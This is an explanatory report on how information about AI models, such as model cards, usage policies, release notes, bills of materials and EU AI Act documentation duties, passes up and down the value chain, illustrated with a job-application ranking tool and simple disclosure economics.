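# How information about AI models passes between developers, deployers and users

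## Who passes information to whom, and in which documents

The AI value chain is the sequence of organisations and people through which an AI model passes, from training to use. Companies nearer to training are upstream, and those nearer to use are downstream. One company may train a model, another build software on it and a third use that software, and the results may affect people who have never dealt with any of them. Each party knows things that others in the chain need to know. The company that trained the model has the test results, while the people working with it see what it does with real cases.

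How much of this knowledge companies have to pass on depends on how they have divided the work. *A typology of the machine learning value chain*, a policy brief from the Washington research institute Brookings, distinguishes seven arrangements. They range from a warehouse operator training a model and using it on its own staff to a maker of exam-proctoring software combining models from several developers. A company that receives the model itself can examine it and train it further, but customers who buy access through an application programming interface (API), which lets them send inputs and get outputs back, can do little except try inputs and trust the documentation. The developer, in turn, learns little about what those customers do with the outputs. Brookings considered this tolerable for generating pictures but worrying for higher-stakes uses.

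### A hiring tool and the people around it

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model, which can do many kinds of task, and a cloud company sells access to it. A software company uses the model to build a tool that reads and scores job applications. An employer buys the tool, its recruiters work from the ranked list, and the applicants get an interview or a rejection. The software company is the integrator, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiters are the end users. EU law calls the integrator a downstream provider and the developer the provider of the model. The ranking affects the applicants most, although they don't use the tool themselves.

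The cloud company must decide whether to sell access to the model, which versions to offer and who can buy them. It needs to know the developer's conditions and the versions' names and retirement dates, and it must pass most of this on to its customers. Some developers control this step directly. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) require a platform to get OpenAI's approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. A product such as the hiring tool does not need this approval just because it runs on a model.

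The integrator must decide whether to build a hiring product on this model and, if so, what to add, such as filters, extra tests, or a screen on which a recruiter confirms each rejection. It needs to know which uses the developer forbids, how the model performs across languages and groups of people, where it fails, and when the developer plans to change it. Within a single company, engineers often skim a document and then ask its author questions. But Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that a team deploying another organisation's model can rarely question the people who made it, so whatever the document leaves unclear tends to stay unclear.

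The employer decides whether to buy the tool, which vacancies to use it for, and how much weight to give its scores. NTIA's *Information Flow* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, gives the example of an employer that might need to know whether the population in the training data resembles its applicant pool, and how the tool's makers guarded against bias. An employer cannot leave these questions to the vendor. Brookings noted that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could investigate employers that hire with such models but could not directly investigate the vendors.

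A recruiter makes a much smaller decision hundreds of times, which is whether to believe a particular applicant's score. Aggregate accuracy helps little with that decision. The recruiter needs to know what the score measures, which kinds of application the tool misjudges, and whether recruiters are allowed and expected to overrule it.

To decide whether to ask for a human review, supply a correction or contest the result, applicants must first know that software ranked them. NTIA observes that people affected by AI may be unaware that any system is being used. Applicants also need the main reasons for the result and the name of someone who can change it.

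### What each document contains

Several of the documents that carry this information follow the example of electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar sheet for the data that developers use to train and test models. The people who create a dataset write its datasheet, mainly for those who might use the data. Its questions fall into seven groups: why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its creators collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Gebru and colleagues wanted creators to write the answers themselves rather than have software fill them in, because they hoped creators would notice problems while writing. They did not offer the datasheet as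 proof of what a dataset contains. If the integrator in the example trained its tool further on past hiring decisions, a datasheet would record which employers and jobs those decisions came from, and who had judged the candidates.

A model card does this for the trained model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, envisaged one or two pages, written by whoever releases the model, in nine sections:

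- model details, including version, licence and a contact for feedback
- intended use, with uses that are out of scope
- factors, such as age group or lighting, that may change performance
- metrics
- evaluation data
- training data
- quantitative results, broken down by those factors
- ethical considerations
- caveats and recommendations

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes cards for a wide readership: engineers, organisations choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to pursue a remedy. Its first example card covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. The card rules out emotion detection as a use, because the people who labelled the training pictures judged facial appearance, not feeling. The results show that the model wrongly labels older men as smiling far more often than it does people in other groups. A second example compares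 two versions of a classifier for abusive comments. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better, which the paper uses to argue for a new card with every release. The paper acknowledges that a card's value depends on the integrity of the person who writes it.

A model is only one part of a product. The hiring tool's results also depend on the instructions that the integrator gives the model, the software that extracts text from a CV and the cut-off for an interview, none of which the developer's model card covers. Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues therefore proposed system cards in *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (2022). A system card sets out the components of a system, how they interact and what data they use. Their employer, Meta, presented the idea in *System Cards, a new resource for understanding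 how AI systems work* (2022) as a way to help everyday users of its services.

Large AI companies now use the name "system card" differently, for long reports on the tests and safeguards of a newly released model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers seven areas: evaluations under the company's policy on catastrophic risk, cybersecurity, harmful requests, the safety of the model when it acts as an agent, alignment (whether the model behaves as its makers intend), the model's possible welfare, and capabilities. An integrator would find a bias benchmark and multilingual results in it, but the table of contents has no heading on recruitment.

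Other companies publish similar material under other names. Amazon's cloud business, AWS (2022), introduced AI Service Cards, each of which gives customers one service's intended uses, limits and recommended settings. Microsoft publishes Transparency Notes. *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, warns that this variety of formats will confuse anyone trying to compare products.

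Instructions for use go from the company that supplies the finished system, which in the example is the integrator, to the deployer, an employer with a decision to make. They have a more specific audience than model cards and system cards, which often address no particular reader. The EU's AI Act requires them for the systems it classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, they must give the supplier's identity and contact details, and the system's intended purpose, level of accuracy and performance limits. The information must be "concise, complete, correct and clear", as well as relevant, accessible and comprehensible to deployers.

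Developers also state how others can and cannot use their models. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) calls such a statement an acceptable use policy. Developers make it binding by writing it into their terms of service or the model's copyright licence. The licence matters most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because the developer can no longer cut off a user who breaks the rules.

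Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to its direct customers, customers who use its models through cloud providers, and end users of products built on those models. It lists screening and ranking job candidates as a high-risk use. A qualified person with authority to change the model's recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and the employer must tell the applicant that AI was involved. The employer need not name Anthropic or the model, so an applicant who receives only this minimum notice would not know which company's system card to look up.

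An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the models, data and software that make up a system. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) compares the software version to an ingredients list. The system's supplier compiles it, chiefly for the customer's security and purchasing staff and the programs they run. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published its first guidance on what the list should contain, grouped into seven clusters. SecurityWeek gives these as metadata, models, key performance indicators, infrastructure, security properties, system-level properties and dataset properties. The guidance is voluntary, though Morgan Lewis thinks it may become an important reference point in contracts and procurement. The employer could use such a list to see which model the hiring tool runs on and whether a newly reported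 flaw affects it.

All of these documents go out of date. A release note, or changelog, is a developer's or integrator's dated record of changes for people who maintain downstream products. Some changes are small. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic listed corrections, including to several charts labelled with the wrong model's name and a benchmark result credited to the wrong setting. Other changes alter what a customer may do. Databricks, a data platform, has included in its documentation a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* made on 7 November 2025, which bans automating high-stakes "decisions" without human review. The policy in force since 20 November 2026 uses the word "actions" instead and specifies that these include transactions and submissions. An integrator working from the old copy could miss the clarification.

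The shortest document is the notice inside the product, such as a line at the top of a chat window, a label on a picture or a warning beside a score. The integrator usually designs it, and it reaches people who will never open a system card. Since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission, providers must design AI systems so that people learn when they are interacting with one directly. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that people must be told no later than the first interaction. Applicants don't interact directly with a system that ranks them out of their sight, so the employer has to tell them about it in some other way, for instance on the application form.

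### What has to travel back upstream

Most of these documents go from the developer towards the user. NTIA stresses that developers can lack information too, and may make inaccurate claims about a model or leave out important limits if they do not know how customers use it. It gives the example of an image generator, whose developer cannot deal with deepfakes at scale without hearing about later adaptations of the model and the incidents they cause.

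Information about a model's errors can start with the people affected by them, as it did in face analysis. Mitchell and colleagues recount that Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and a colleague then measured the problem. According to figures that Gebru and colleagues cite from that work, three commercial gender classifiers were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but had error rates as high as 33% on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues write that systematic errors of this kind came to light only after the models were in use and affected users reported their experiences.

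In the hiring example, the employer has evidence that nobody upstream can produce. It can compare scores with the recruiters' judgement, and later with how the new staff performed. It may also notice changes in its applicants, which can make the tool worse even if nobody changes the model. The Institute for Workplace Equality, in a report that NTIA quotes, explains that a hiring algorithm may have learned from existing employees, who differ from applicants, and that both the applicants and the jobs change over time.

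The channels for such reports carry less information than those going downstream. Mitchell and colleagues include a feedback contact in the model card. Anthropic asks users to report inaccurate, biased or harmful outputs by email or with a thumbs-down button. A developer can learn very little from a thumbs-down on one odd ranking, since it doesn't include the tool's version, the employer's cut-off or the number of similar cases. In a comment quoted in NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), the firm Protofect proposed that deployers record what they deployed, what changed between development and deployment, and what problems arose. An integrator with such records from twenty employers could distinguish a defect in its own software from a weakness in the underlying model and send the developer a report it could act on.

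### Seven tests of a useful statement

A document can exist without giving its readers the information they need. Winecoff and Bogen reviewed 37 proposed documentation frameworks and 22 empirical studies, and argue that no single form of documentation can serve every kind of reader equally well. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) start from the decision the reader has to make, and borrow quality standards from financial and sustainability reporting, including accuracy, clarity and timeliness. Their list and the wording of Article 13 suggest seven tests for any statement passed along the chain, in either direction.

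A statement is *complete* if it covers what the reader's decision depends on, including what nobody has tested. It is *accurate* if it is true of the version the reader has. It is *specific* if a different statement could have led that reader to a different choice. It is *understandable* if a person with the reader's training can say what follows from it. It is *findable* if the reader comes across it where they make the decision, without already knowing it exists. It is *timely* if it arrives before the decision and its author updates it when the model changes. It is *checkable* if the reader, or someone the reader trusts, can test it against evidence. Checking often requires access to the system as well as a document, which is why NTIA recommends combining information that companies disclose with information that outsiders can get from the system themselves.

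The introduction to Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 contains the sentence "Output quality varies by language." It can be compared with a notice that the integrator in the example might send to employers. The notice and its figures are invented.

> In October 2026, we tested ranking tool 3.2 on 2,000 applications in English and 500 in Polish, all of which two recruiters had judged qualified. The tool placed 6% of the English applications and 19% of the Polish ones below the interview line. We have not tested other languages. Someone who reads Polish should check any Polish application below the line before you reject it. You can ask us for the test set and repeat the test. We will retest the tool and write to you before we change the underlying model.

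| Test | "Output quality varies by language" | The integrator's notice |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Names no language and no size of difference | Covers two languages and admits the gap beyond them; nothing on age or sex |
| Accurate | True, and so broad that hardly any result could contradict it | Gives figures for a named version, which hold only if the test was sound |
| Specific | Changes no decision about any application | Leads to a rule for one group of applications |
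| Understandable | Plain words, but no consequence for the reader | A recruiter has to grasp only the interview line |
| Findable | On page 11 of more than 200 | Good beside the ranked list, poor in an annex to the contract |
| Timely | Came out with the model, in time for the integrator | Dated, with a promise of warning before the next change |
| Checkable | No method given and no pointer to results | Customers can repeat the test |

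The sentence is accurate, and the card gives more detail in a section on multilingual performance nearly 190 pages later. But the notice gives the employer figures it can act on. If 200 qualified people apply in Polish, the employer can expect the tool to put about 38 of them below the line, compared with about 12 of 200 who apply in English, and can set a recruiter's hours accordingly.

The tests also conflict. Adding results for age, sex and thirty more languages would make the notice more complete but harder for a recruiter to use, which is one reason to have both a long document and a short one. The integrator could not have written even the short document alone. It needed the developer to say which model version was running and when that would change, and employers to supply real applications in Polish and recruiters who could judge them.

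## Why information is lost between one company and the next

The integrator's notice about Polish applications depended on several companies knowing one another and passing on what they knew. Researchers give several reasons why this often fails, and each calls for a different remedy. A company may not know who else is in the chain, or information may degrade as it passes between companies. The developer and deployer may each have only part of the information needed for a decision, or a company may prefer not to share what it knows.

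### What each company can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those companies deal with in turn. Beyond that, it may not know who takes part or what data they exchange. The employer in the hiring example knows the software company and may know whose model the tool runs on, but is unlikely to know who labelled the model's training data.

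Information is lost partly because contracts usually bind only neighbouring companies. The chain of companies can also change from one use to the next. Cobbe and colleagues describe a video system in which detecting a face triggers a call to a separate recognition service, which has its own suppliers, and the result triggers a third system that raises an alert. The companies involved depend on what the camera records, so a complete list may exist only afterwards.

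This loss of information is a problem for risk assessment, which requires knowing both how a developer made a model and where a deployer uses it. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases no company knows enough about both. They expect model cards and datasheets to be of limited help, because these describe single points in the chain and the missing information is about the connections between those points. They also note that a provider monitoring the use of its service can see only a step or two along the chain. They suggest tracing data flows between companies and using "know your customer" checks like those in banking.

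A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user's input. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that every organisation in a chain can add its own system prompt and can see only that one. Suppose a supplier uses its prompt to instruct the model not to mention anyone's health, and the integrator uses its own to request a summary of gaps in an applicant's career. The summary might then present medical leave as an unexplained gap, which neither company could have predicted from its own prompt.

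*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea as a graph. Each model or dataset is a node, and an arrow runs from it to whatever someone makes with it. A company knows the graph up to *m* arrows upstream and can't see any interaction beyond that. For instance, it might fine-tune a model on a dataset without knowing that the dataset overlaps with the model's original training data. The new model may be overconfident on the shared material, and the company has no reason to check for this.

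Cobbe and colleagues argue from the structure of the industry and do not measure how far along the supply chain anyone can see. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring this in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. They searched the web for documents about 36 large model providers and used a language model to extract the relationships between organisations. From more than 13,000 documents, dated November 2022 to October 2026, they identified about 9,700 organisations and kept the 4,520 that appeared at least three times.

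An outsider with a search engine can therefore see well beyond two steps around the largest companies. But public documents omit private deals, and the map is densest around the large providers because the search started there. The map also links organisations rather than product versions, so an employer might learn from it that its vendor is a customer of a certain developer, but not which model scored last week's applicants. It also doesn't show what the companies know from their contracts. The map suggests that details beyond the horizon are harder to find than the names of the major suppliers.

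A company may know little about a model even when it deals directly with the supplier, if it can reach the model only through an API. *Reconciling the AI Value Chain with the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (Engler and Renda, 2022) recommends that the law discourage this arrangement for high-risk systems, which would shorten the chain instead of improving the documents.

A warning can still reach an employer through companies that have never heard of one another, as long as each company passes it on, so the horizon alone does not explain why information is lost.

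### What happens to a fact on the way

Much information can be lost along a chain even if each link passes on most of what it receives. If each link passes on a given fact with probability 0.8, independently of the others, the fact survives four links with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. For 80% of facts to survive four links, each link would have to pass on about 95% of the facts it receives.

The assumption of independence matters a great deal. Suppose instead that every company passes on the same 80% of facts, such as a model's name, and none passes on the other 20%, such as an embarrassing test result. Then 80% of facts reach the end, however many links the chain has. Real chains presumably fall somewhere between these two cases. A developer can also bypass the chain by publishing a document that everyone downstream can read.

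In this illustration a fact either arrives or doesn't, but Hopkins and colleagues studied information that arrives in altered form. Their example is also a hiring tool, in which one service turns scanned documents into text, another extracts the relevant details and a third predicts the candidate's quality. The employer has to explain the result to an applicant.

They consider one common kind of explanation, which methods such as LIME produce. The software makes many small random changes to an application, records how the output moves, and fits the straight-line rule that best predicts those movements. For a model *g* and an input *z*, the explanation is the matrix *W* that minimises the average of

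‖*g*(*z* + δ*u*) − *g*(*z*) − *W*ᵀ*u*‖²

over random changes *u*, where δ sets their size. *W* is in effect a list of weights, one for each feature of the application.

A company that can query the whole system can calculate these weights directly, producing what Hopkins and colleagues call the end-to-end explanation. Otherwise, each supplier calculates the weights for its own model, and the next company uses the chain rule of calculus to multiply those weights by its own. The result is the supply-chain explanation. Suppose an extra year of experience raises a "seniority" measure by 2 points, and each of those points raises the final score by 3, so the year adds 6 points to the score. If both companies overestimate their weight by 10%, the applicant is told that the year adds about 7.3 points (2.2 × 3.3), which is 21% too much.

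Hopkins and colleagues prove a general result for a chain of *d* models without branches. They assume that the models are smooth and that each company's estimation errors are random, average zero and do not depend on anything upstream. The expected squared error at the end of the chain is then at most

*C*ᵈ⁻¹ × (error at the top) + *K* × (1 + *C* + … + *C*ᵈ⁻²),

where *C* and *K* are constants. They describe this as error that grows exponentially with the length of the chain. According to the proof in the longer version of *AI Supply Chains* (2025), *C* is the sum of two terms. One is a bound on how strongly a single model magnifies small changes in its input, and the other reflects the noise in each explanation. The bound therefore grows exponentially only if *C* is greater than 1. If *C* is smaller, the bound levels off.

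The true effects shrink along with the errors, so the errors can still grow relative to them. If every model in a chain halves the effect of a change, and each company's estimate of this 0.5 is typically off by 0.1, the typical error for one model is 20% of the true effect. After four models, the error has fallen to about 0.026, but the true effect has fallen to 0.0625, so the error is now 41% of it. Applicants who want to know what counted most against them need the relative sizes of the effects to be right.

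Hopkins and colleagues then simulated chains with branches, in which each model had several suppliers and each supplier had several of its own. The models were small neural networks, trained on artificial data with 12 features. In each of 50 runs, the researchers compared the two kinds of explanation for 100 inputs, using three measures:

- cosine similarity, which shows whether the two explanations point in the same direction
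- mean squared error, the average squared difference between their weights
- recourse error, which is how much further applicants would have to change their application to reverse the result if they followed the supply-chain explanation instead of the end-to-end one

Similarity fell as chains became longer and wider. The squared error rose for the median input and at the 90th percentile. It seemed to fall slightly at the 10th percentile, where the errors were tiny. Recourse error also rose, and following the supply-chain explanation consistently took more effort. As a result, an applicant could spend time improving the wrong things.

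The simulation supports the direction of the effect but not its size in any real product. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that their training conditions may not be realistic and that untrained networks would have worked as well. They also assume that the last company in the chain does not query its suppliers' models itself. It could, but one explanation typically takes hundreds or thousands of queries. This can multiply the cost by several orders of magnitude, so some of the information loss depends on what companies are willing to pay for.

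They suggest that their result is a reason to be careful with any information that passes along a chain. The result applies most directly to numbers that each company recalculates. Errors don't multiply when an integrator copies a sentence such as "We have not tested Polish" word for word into its own instructions. The greater danger with written warnings is that someone shortens them or leaves them out.

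A company that has lost a fact about a component often can't recover it by inspecting the finished model, because training blends the contributions of different components. In another experiment, Hopkins and colleagues trained more than 10,000 image classifiers to tell land birds from water birds. They required some of the original models to meet a fairness criterion, treating pictures with different backgrounds alike, and then fine-tuned the models under separate criteria. The original criterion affected the trade-off between accuracy and fairness more than the later one did. Fine-tuning could undo the original criterion, but it made the model worse in other ways. An integrator whose model had a disappointing trade-off would not know whether the cause was its own data or a choice the developer made earlier.

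### When each side has half the answer

Even if a developer told the deployer everything it knew, gaps would remain, because some questions can't be answered without facts that only the deployer has. NTIA's *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) therefore calls for information to flow in both directions.

Take an invented classifier that flags forged certificates in job applications. The developer knows from its tests that the classifier catches 90% of forgeries and wrongly flags 1% of genuine certificates. The employer knows how common forgeries are among its applicants. A recruiter looking at an alert wants to know how likely it is that this certificate is a forgery. If *p* is the share of forgeries among all certificates, the share of alerts that are correct is

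0.9*p* / (0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)).

For 100,000 certificates this gives:

| | One forgery in 1,000 | One forgery in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Forgeries | 100 | 10,000 |
| Forgeries flagged | 90 | 9,000 |
| Genuine certificates flagged | 999 | 900 |
| Alerts that are correct | 8% | 91% |
| Overall accuracy | 99.0% | 98.1% |

An alert from the same classifier justifies a phone call to the applicant in one company and a serious accusation in the other. Half of the alerts are correct when *p*, the share of certificates that are forged, is about one in 91. To calculate the share of correct alerts for a particular customer, the developer needs *p* from the customer, or the customer needs the two error rates from the developer.

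A single accuracy figure would not help. Accuracy is slightly higher where 92% of the alerts are wrong, because nearly all the certificates there are genuine and the classifier correctly leaves most of them unflagged. A classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate there. If the developer had tested equal numbers of forged and genuine certificates, it could truthfully report that 99% of alerts were correct.

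The employer may want the classifier because it doesn't know how many forgeries it receives. It would then have to check a random sample by hand to estimate the number. The error rates the developer measured may also not hold for this employer's applicants. For example, if many of them have foreign certificates, the false alarm rate might be 2% instead of 1%. If one certificate in 1,000 is a forgery, only 4% of alerts would then be correct. The employer therefore needs to know which kinds of certificate the developer tested, as well as the error rates.

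The developer can narrow this gap with little effort by publishing both error rates, describing the test data and adding a table of results for several values of *p*. The employer can then find its own row without disclosing anything about its applicants. But a developer that never hears back from its customers can't adjust the alert threshold to suit them or find out that the rates have changed.

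Other risks are harder to deal with because no company knows about them in advance. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that a company may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when technologies from several companies interact. These may not appear until someone puts the system into use, in which case the developer has nothing to disclose beforehand and the first useful information has to come from the deployer.

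### Why a seller might stay silent

Everything described so far could happen even among companies that want to share what they know. According to an economic argument now called unravelling, competition should make even reluctant sellers disclose information. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of it in 1981.

Suppose five developers each sell one model, with qualities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Buyers know this range but can't tell the models apart, and they pay for the quality they expect. If every developer stays silent, buyers pay 3 for any model. The developers of the two best models therefore gain by proving their models' quality. The remaining models average 2, so the developer of the model with quality 3 gains by doing the same, and then so does the developer of the model with quality 2. Only the developer of the worst model stays silent, and buyers correctly infer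 from its silence that its model is poor.

If this worked for AI, a blank space in a model card would be as informative as an entry, and there would be little need to require disclosure. But the argument holds only if sellers know the quality of their products and can prove it at no cost, and if buyers agree on what quality is and notice when a seller discloses nothing. It also leaves out everyone else who might read the disclosure.

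In *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed evidence mainly from healthcare, education and finance, and found that unravelling often fails even in older markets. They count a seller's statement as disclosure only if others can verify it independently. Many statements about AI models do not meet that standard. A customer with API access can repeat a benchmark if the developer has described the settings, but can't check a claim about training data. A developer with a good model gains little from making a truthful claim if a developer with a poor model can safely make the same one.

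Selective disclosure can mislead even when every statement is true. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a salesman whose chart shows that one furnace costs less than another over its lifetime. The chart may be accurate and still be the only one of ten that favours that furnace. AI developers can choose which benchmark results to report in the same way.

Sellers may also not know the quality of what they sell. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* considers a seller whose test is occasionally inconclusive. The seller announces good results and withholds bad ones, and buyers can't tell whether a silent seller got a bad result or an inconclusive one. Suppose that half of 100 models are good and that the test is inconclusive for 20 of them, 10 good and 10 bad. Forty developers announce good results and the other 60 stay silent, including 10 with good models. A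 silent developer's model then has a one in six chance of being good, whereas under full unravelling it would have none. This seems a serious problem for general-purpose models, which have far more possible uses than anyone tests. If a developer publishes no results for Polish, an employer can't tell whether the developer never tested the model in Polish or tested it and got a bad result.

Cost has a similar effect. If proving quality cost each of the five developers 1.2, those with qualities 4 and 5 would still do it. The developer with quality 3 would not, because it would be left with 1.8, compared with 2 for staying silent. Buyers then couldn't tell the three weakest models apart. Adding more companies that could disclose information to the chain doesn't necessarily help. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that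 when disclosure is costly, each sender may reveal less if others reveal more, and an additional sender can leave the receiver worse off. For example, a developer and an integrator might each leave an expensive test to the other.

Differences in what buyers want can also lead a company to withhold information. *Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) considers products with several attributes and customers with varied tastes. It finds that under some combinations of tastes, a firm with a high-quality product may stay silent even if disclosure costs nothing. General-purpose AI models are a good example of such products, since an employer, a hospital and a games studio would rank them differently.

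Buyers may also fail to notice what sellers leave out. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a simple game in which senders chose whether to reveal private information. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what was withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. On average, senders predicted the receivers' reactions accurately. The game did not involve AI, and professional buyers may be warier, but an employer gets little of the feedback that would correct its mistake, because it seldom finds out that an applicant it rejected would have done the job well.

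This may be the easiest failed assumption to fix. An article on the economics site VoxEU advises policymakers to help customers understand what a company's silence may mean. For AI, a form could require an entry for every language or group of people and allow "not tested" as an answer. That would show gaps in testing, but not whether the other entries were true.

If a developer publishes a document about a model, rivals may learn from it how to copy the model, and lawyers may use an admitted weakness as evidence that the developer knew of a danger. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers commercial confidentiality the most likely reason why companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves, although vendors' own explanations for their silence are a separate kind of evidence. Cobbe and colleagues add that providers use their service agreements to keep wide control over a product while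 disclaiming liability for what happens through its use. Such a provider has less to gain from investigating how its model performs for customers.

A developer can tell an integrator more under a confidentiality agreement than it would publish. The agreement keeps the information from rivals, but may also forbid the integrator from sharing it with the employer.

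## What the law obliges developers to tell the companies that build on their models

The EU's AI Act imposes disclosure duties at every link of the hiring tool's chain, because it classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. Only the first of these duties clearly applies today, since the EU postponed most of the others in July 2026.

| Link | Provision | What has to pass | Start for the hiring tool |
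|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to integrator | Article 53(1)(b) and Annex XII | A description of the model, its data and how to build on it | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| Any supplier to integrator | Article 25(4) | Whatever the integrator needs to comply, set out in a written agreement | 2 December 2027 |
| Integrator to employer | Article 13 | Instructions for use | 2 December 2027 |
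| Employer to applicant | Articles 26 and 86 | Notice that the employer uses the tool, and an explanation on request | 2 December 2027 for the notice, probably the same for the explanation |

### From the developer to the integrator

Article 53(1)(b) requires the developer of a general-purpose model to write documentation for companies that intend to build the model into their own systems, and to keep it up to date. The documentation has to give these companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act. It also has to contain certain minimum items, which the European Commission's *Annex XII* page sets out:

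- the tasks the model is for and the kinds of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policy and the licence
- the release date and methods of distribution
- how the model interacts with other hardware and software, and the relevant software versions
- the architecture and number of parameters
- the type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the technical means, such as instructions and tools, for building the model into a system
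- the type and origin of the training, testing and validation data, and how the developer curated them

Most of the items on the list help an engineer get the model running. Test results are not among them, so a developer could complete every item without mentioning that its model handles Polish CVs badly. That omission might still breach the general part of the duty, because an integrator unaware of a serious weakness hardly has a good understanding of the model's limitations. The Act leaves open how much the general wording adds to the list.

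The developer also has to keep a second, fuller file for the authorities. According to the text of the law in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, this file covers the training and testing process and the results of the model's evaluation. The developer hands it over only when the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for general-purpose models, or a national authority requests it. Annex XI lists the contents. It repeats much of Annex XII and adds:

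- the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the developer optimised the model for
- how much data the developer used, and how it obtained and selected the data
- its measures for detecting unsuitable sources and bias in the data
- the computing power, training time and energy that the model took

For models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models, the file must also describe evaluation methods and results, any adversarial testing and the system's architecture. A company building a hiring tool would find the entry on bias more useful than most of Annex XII, but the Act reserves that entry for officials.

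The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, puts both lists into one *Model Documentation Form*. Boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or integrators. Developers should give integrators the items marked for them without waiting for a request. Developers can sign the Code or show in some other way that they comply with the law.

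Integrators receive the names of the developer and the model, the model's versions and release dates, and the names of any earlier models it derives from. They also learn its architecture, the inputs and outputs it handles, its licence, its intended and prohibited uses, and the hardware and software it needs. They get only a broad range for the model's size, while the AI Office can ask for the parameter count. They learn the types and origins of the data and the methods used to curate it. The form reserves some information for authorities: the developer's reasons for the model's design, the details of how it obtained the data, its checks for bias, and the figures on computing power and energy.

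DAC Beachcroft's *The EU AI Act and General Purpose AI Models* explains that signatories must publish contact details for integrators' information requests and answer them within 14 days. The Code allows longer in exceptional circumstances. Integrators can also request information beyond the form if they need it to understand the relevant capabilities and limits or to comply with the Act. A question about test results in Polish seems to qualify, although the developer can still object that an answer would reveal a trade secret.

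Nobody else in the chain has these rights, so the employer and the applicant are not entitled to see the form. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, criticises the Code in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* because signatories don't have to publish the documentation. The Act does require developers to publish a summary of the content they trained on, but this mainly serves copyright holders.

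Some integrators have no right to the Annex XII documentation either. Steptoe's *Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI models* (2024) describes an exemption for models with a free and open-source licence and public parameters, unless they present systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also says that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model takes on the duties of a model provider only in exceptional cases.

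### Enforcement since August 2026

In the first year of the duty to inform integrators, developers faced no penalty for breaching it. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission gained powers on 2 August 2026 to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrections, and fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

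The AI Office sent model developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such developers, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office now expects developers to have their documentation ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates the requests to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30. Mills lists the topics as safety, security and copyright, which suggests that documentation for integrators was not the first priority.

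Integrators can also start a case themselves. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) invites complaints from companies that believe a developer has broken the rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to inform them. The complainant must identify itself, explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider and give the Commission enough information to assess the complaint. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a small company may still hesitate to complain about the only supplier of its main component, especially if it could be identified from the facts of the case.

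### What the 2026 amendment added

The rest of the chain depends on the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the EU changed before they began to apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and rewrote two paragraphs of Article 25, which governs responsibilities along the value chain.

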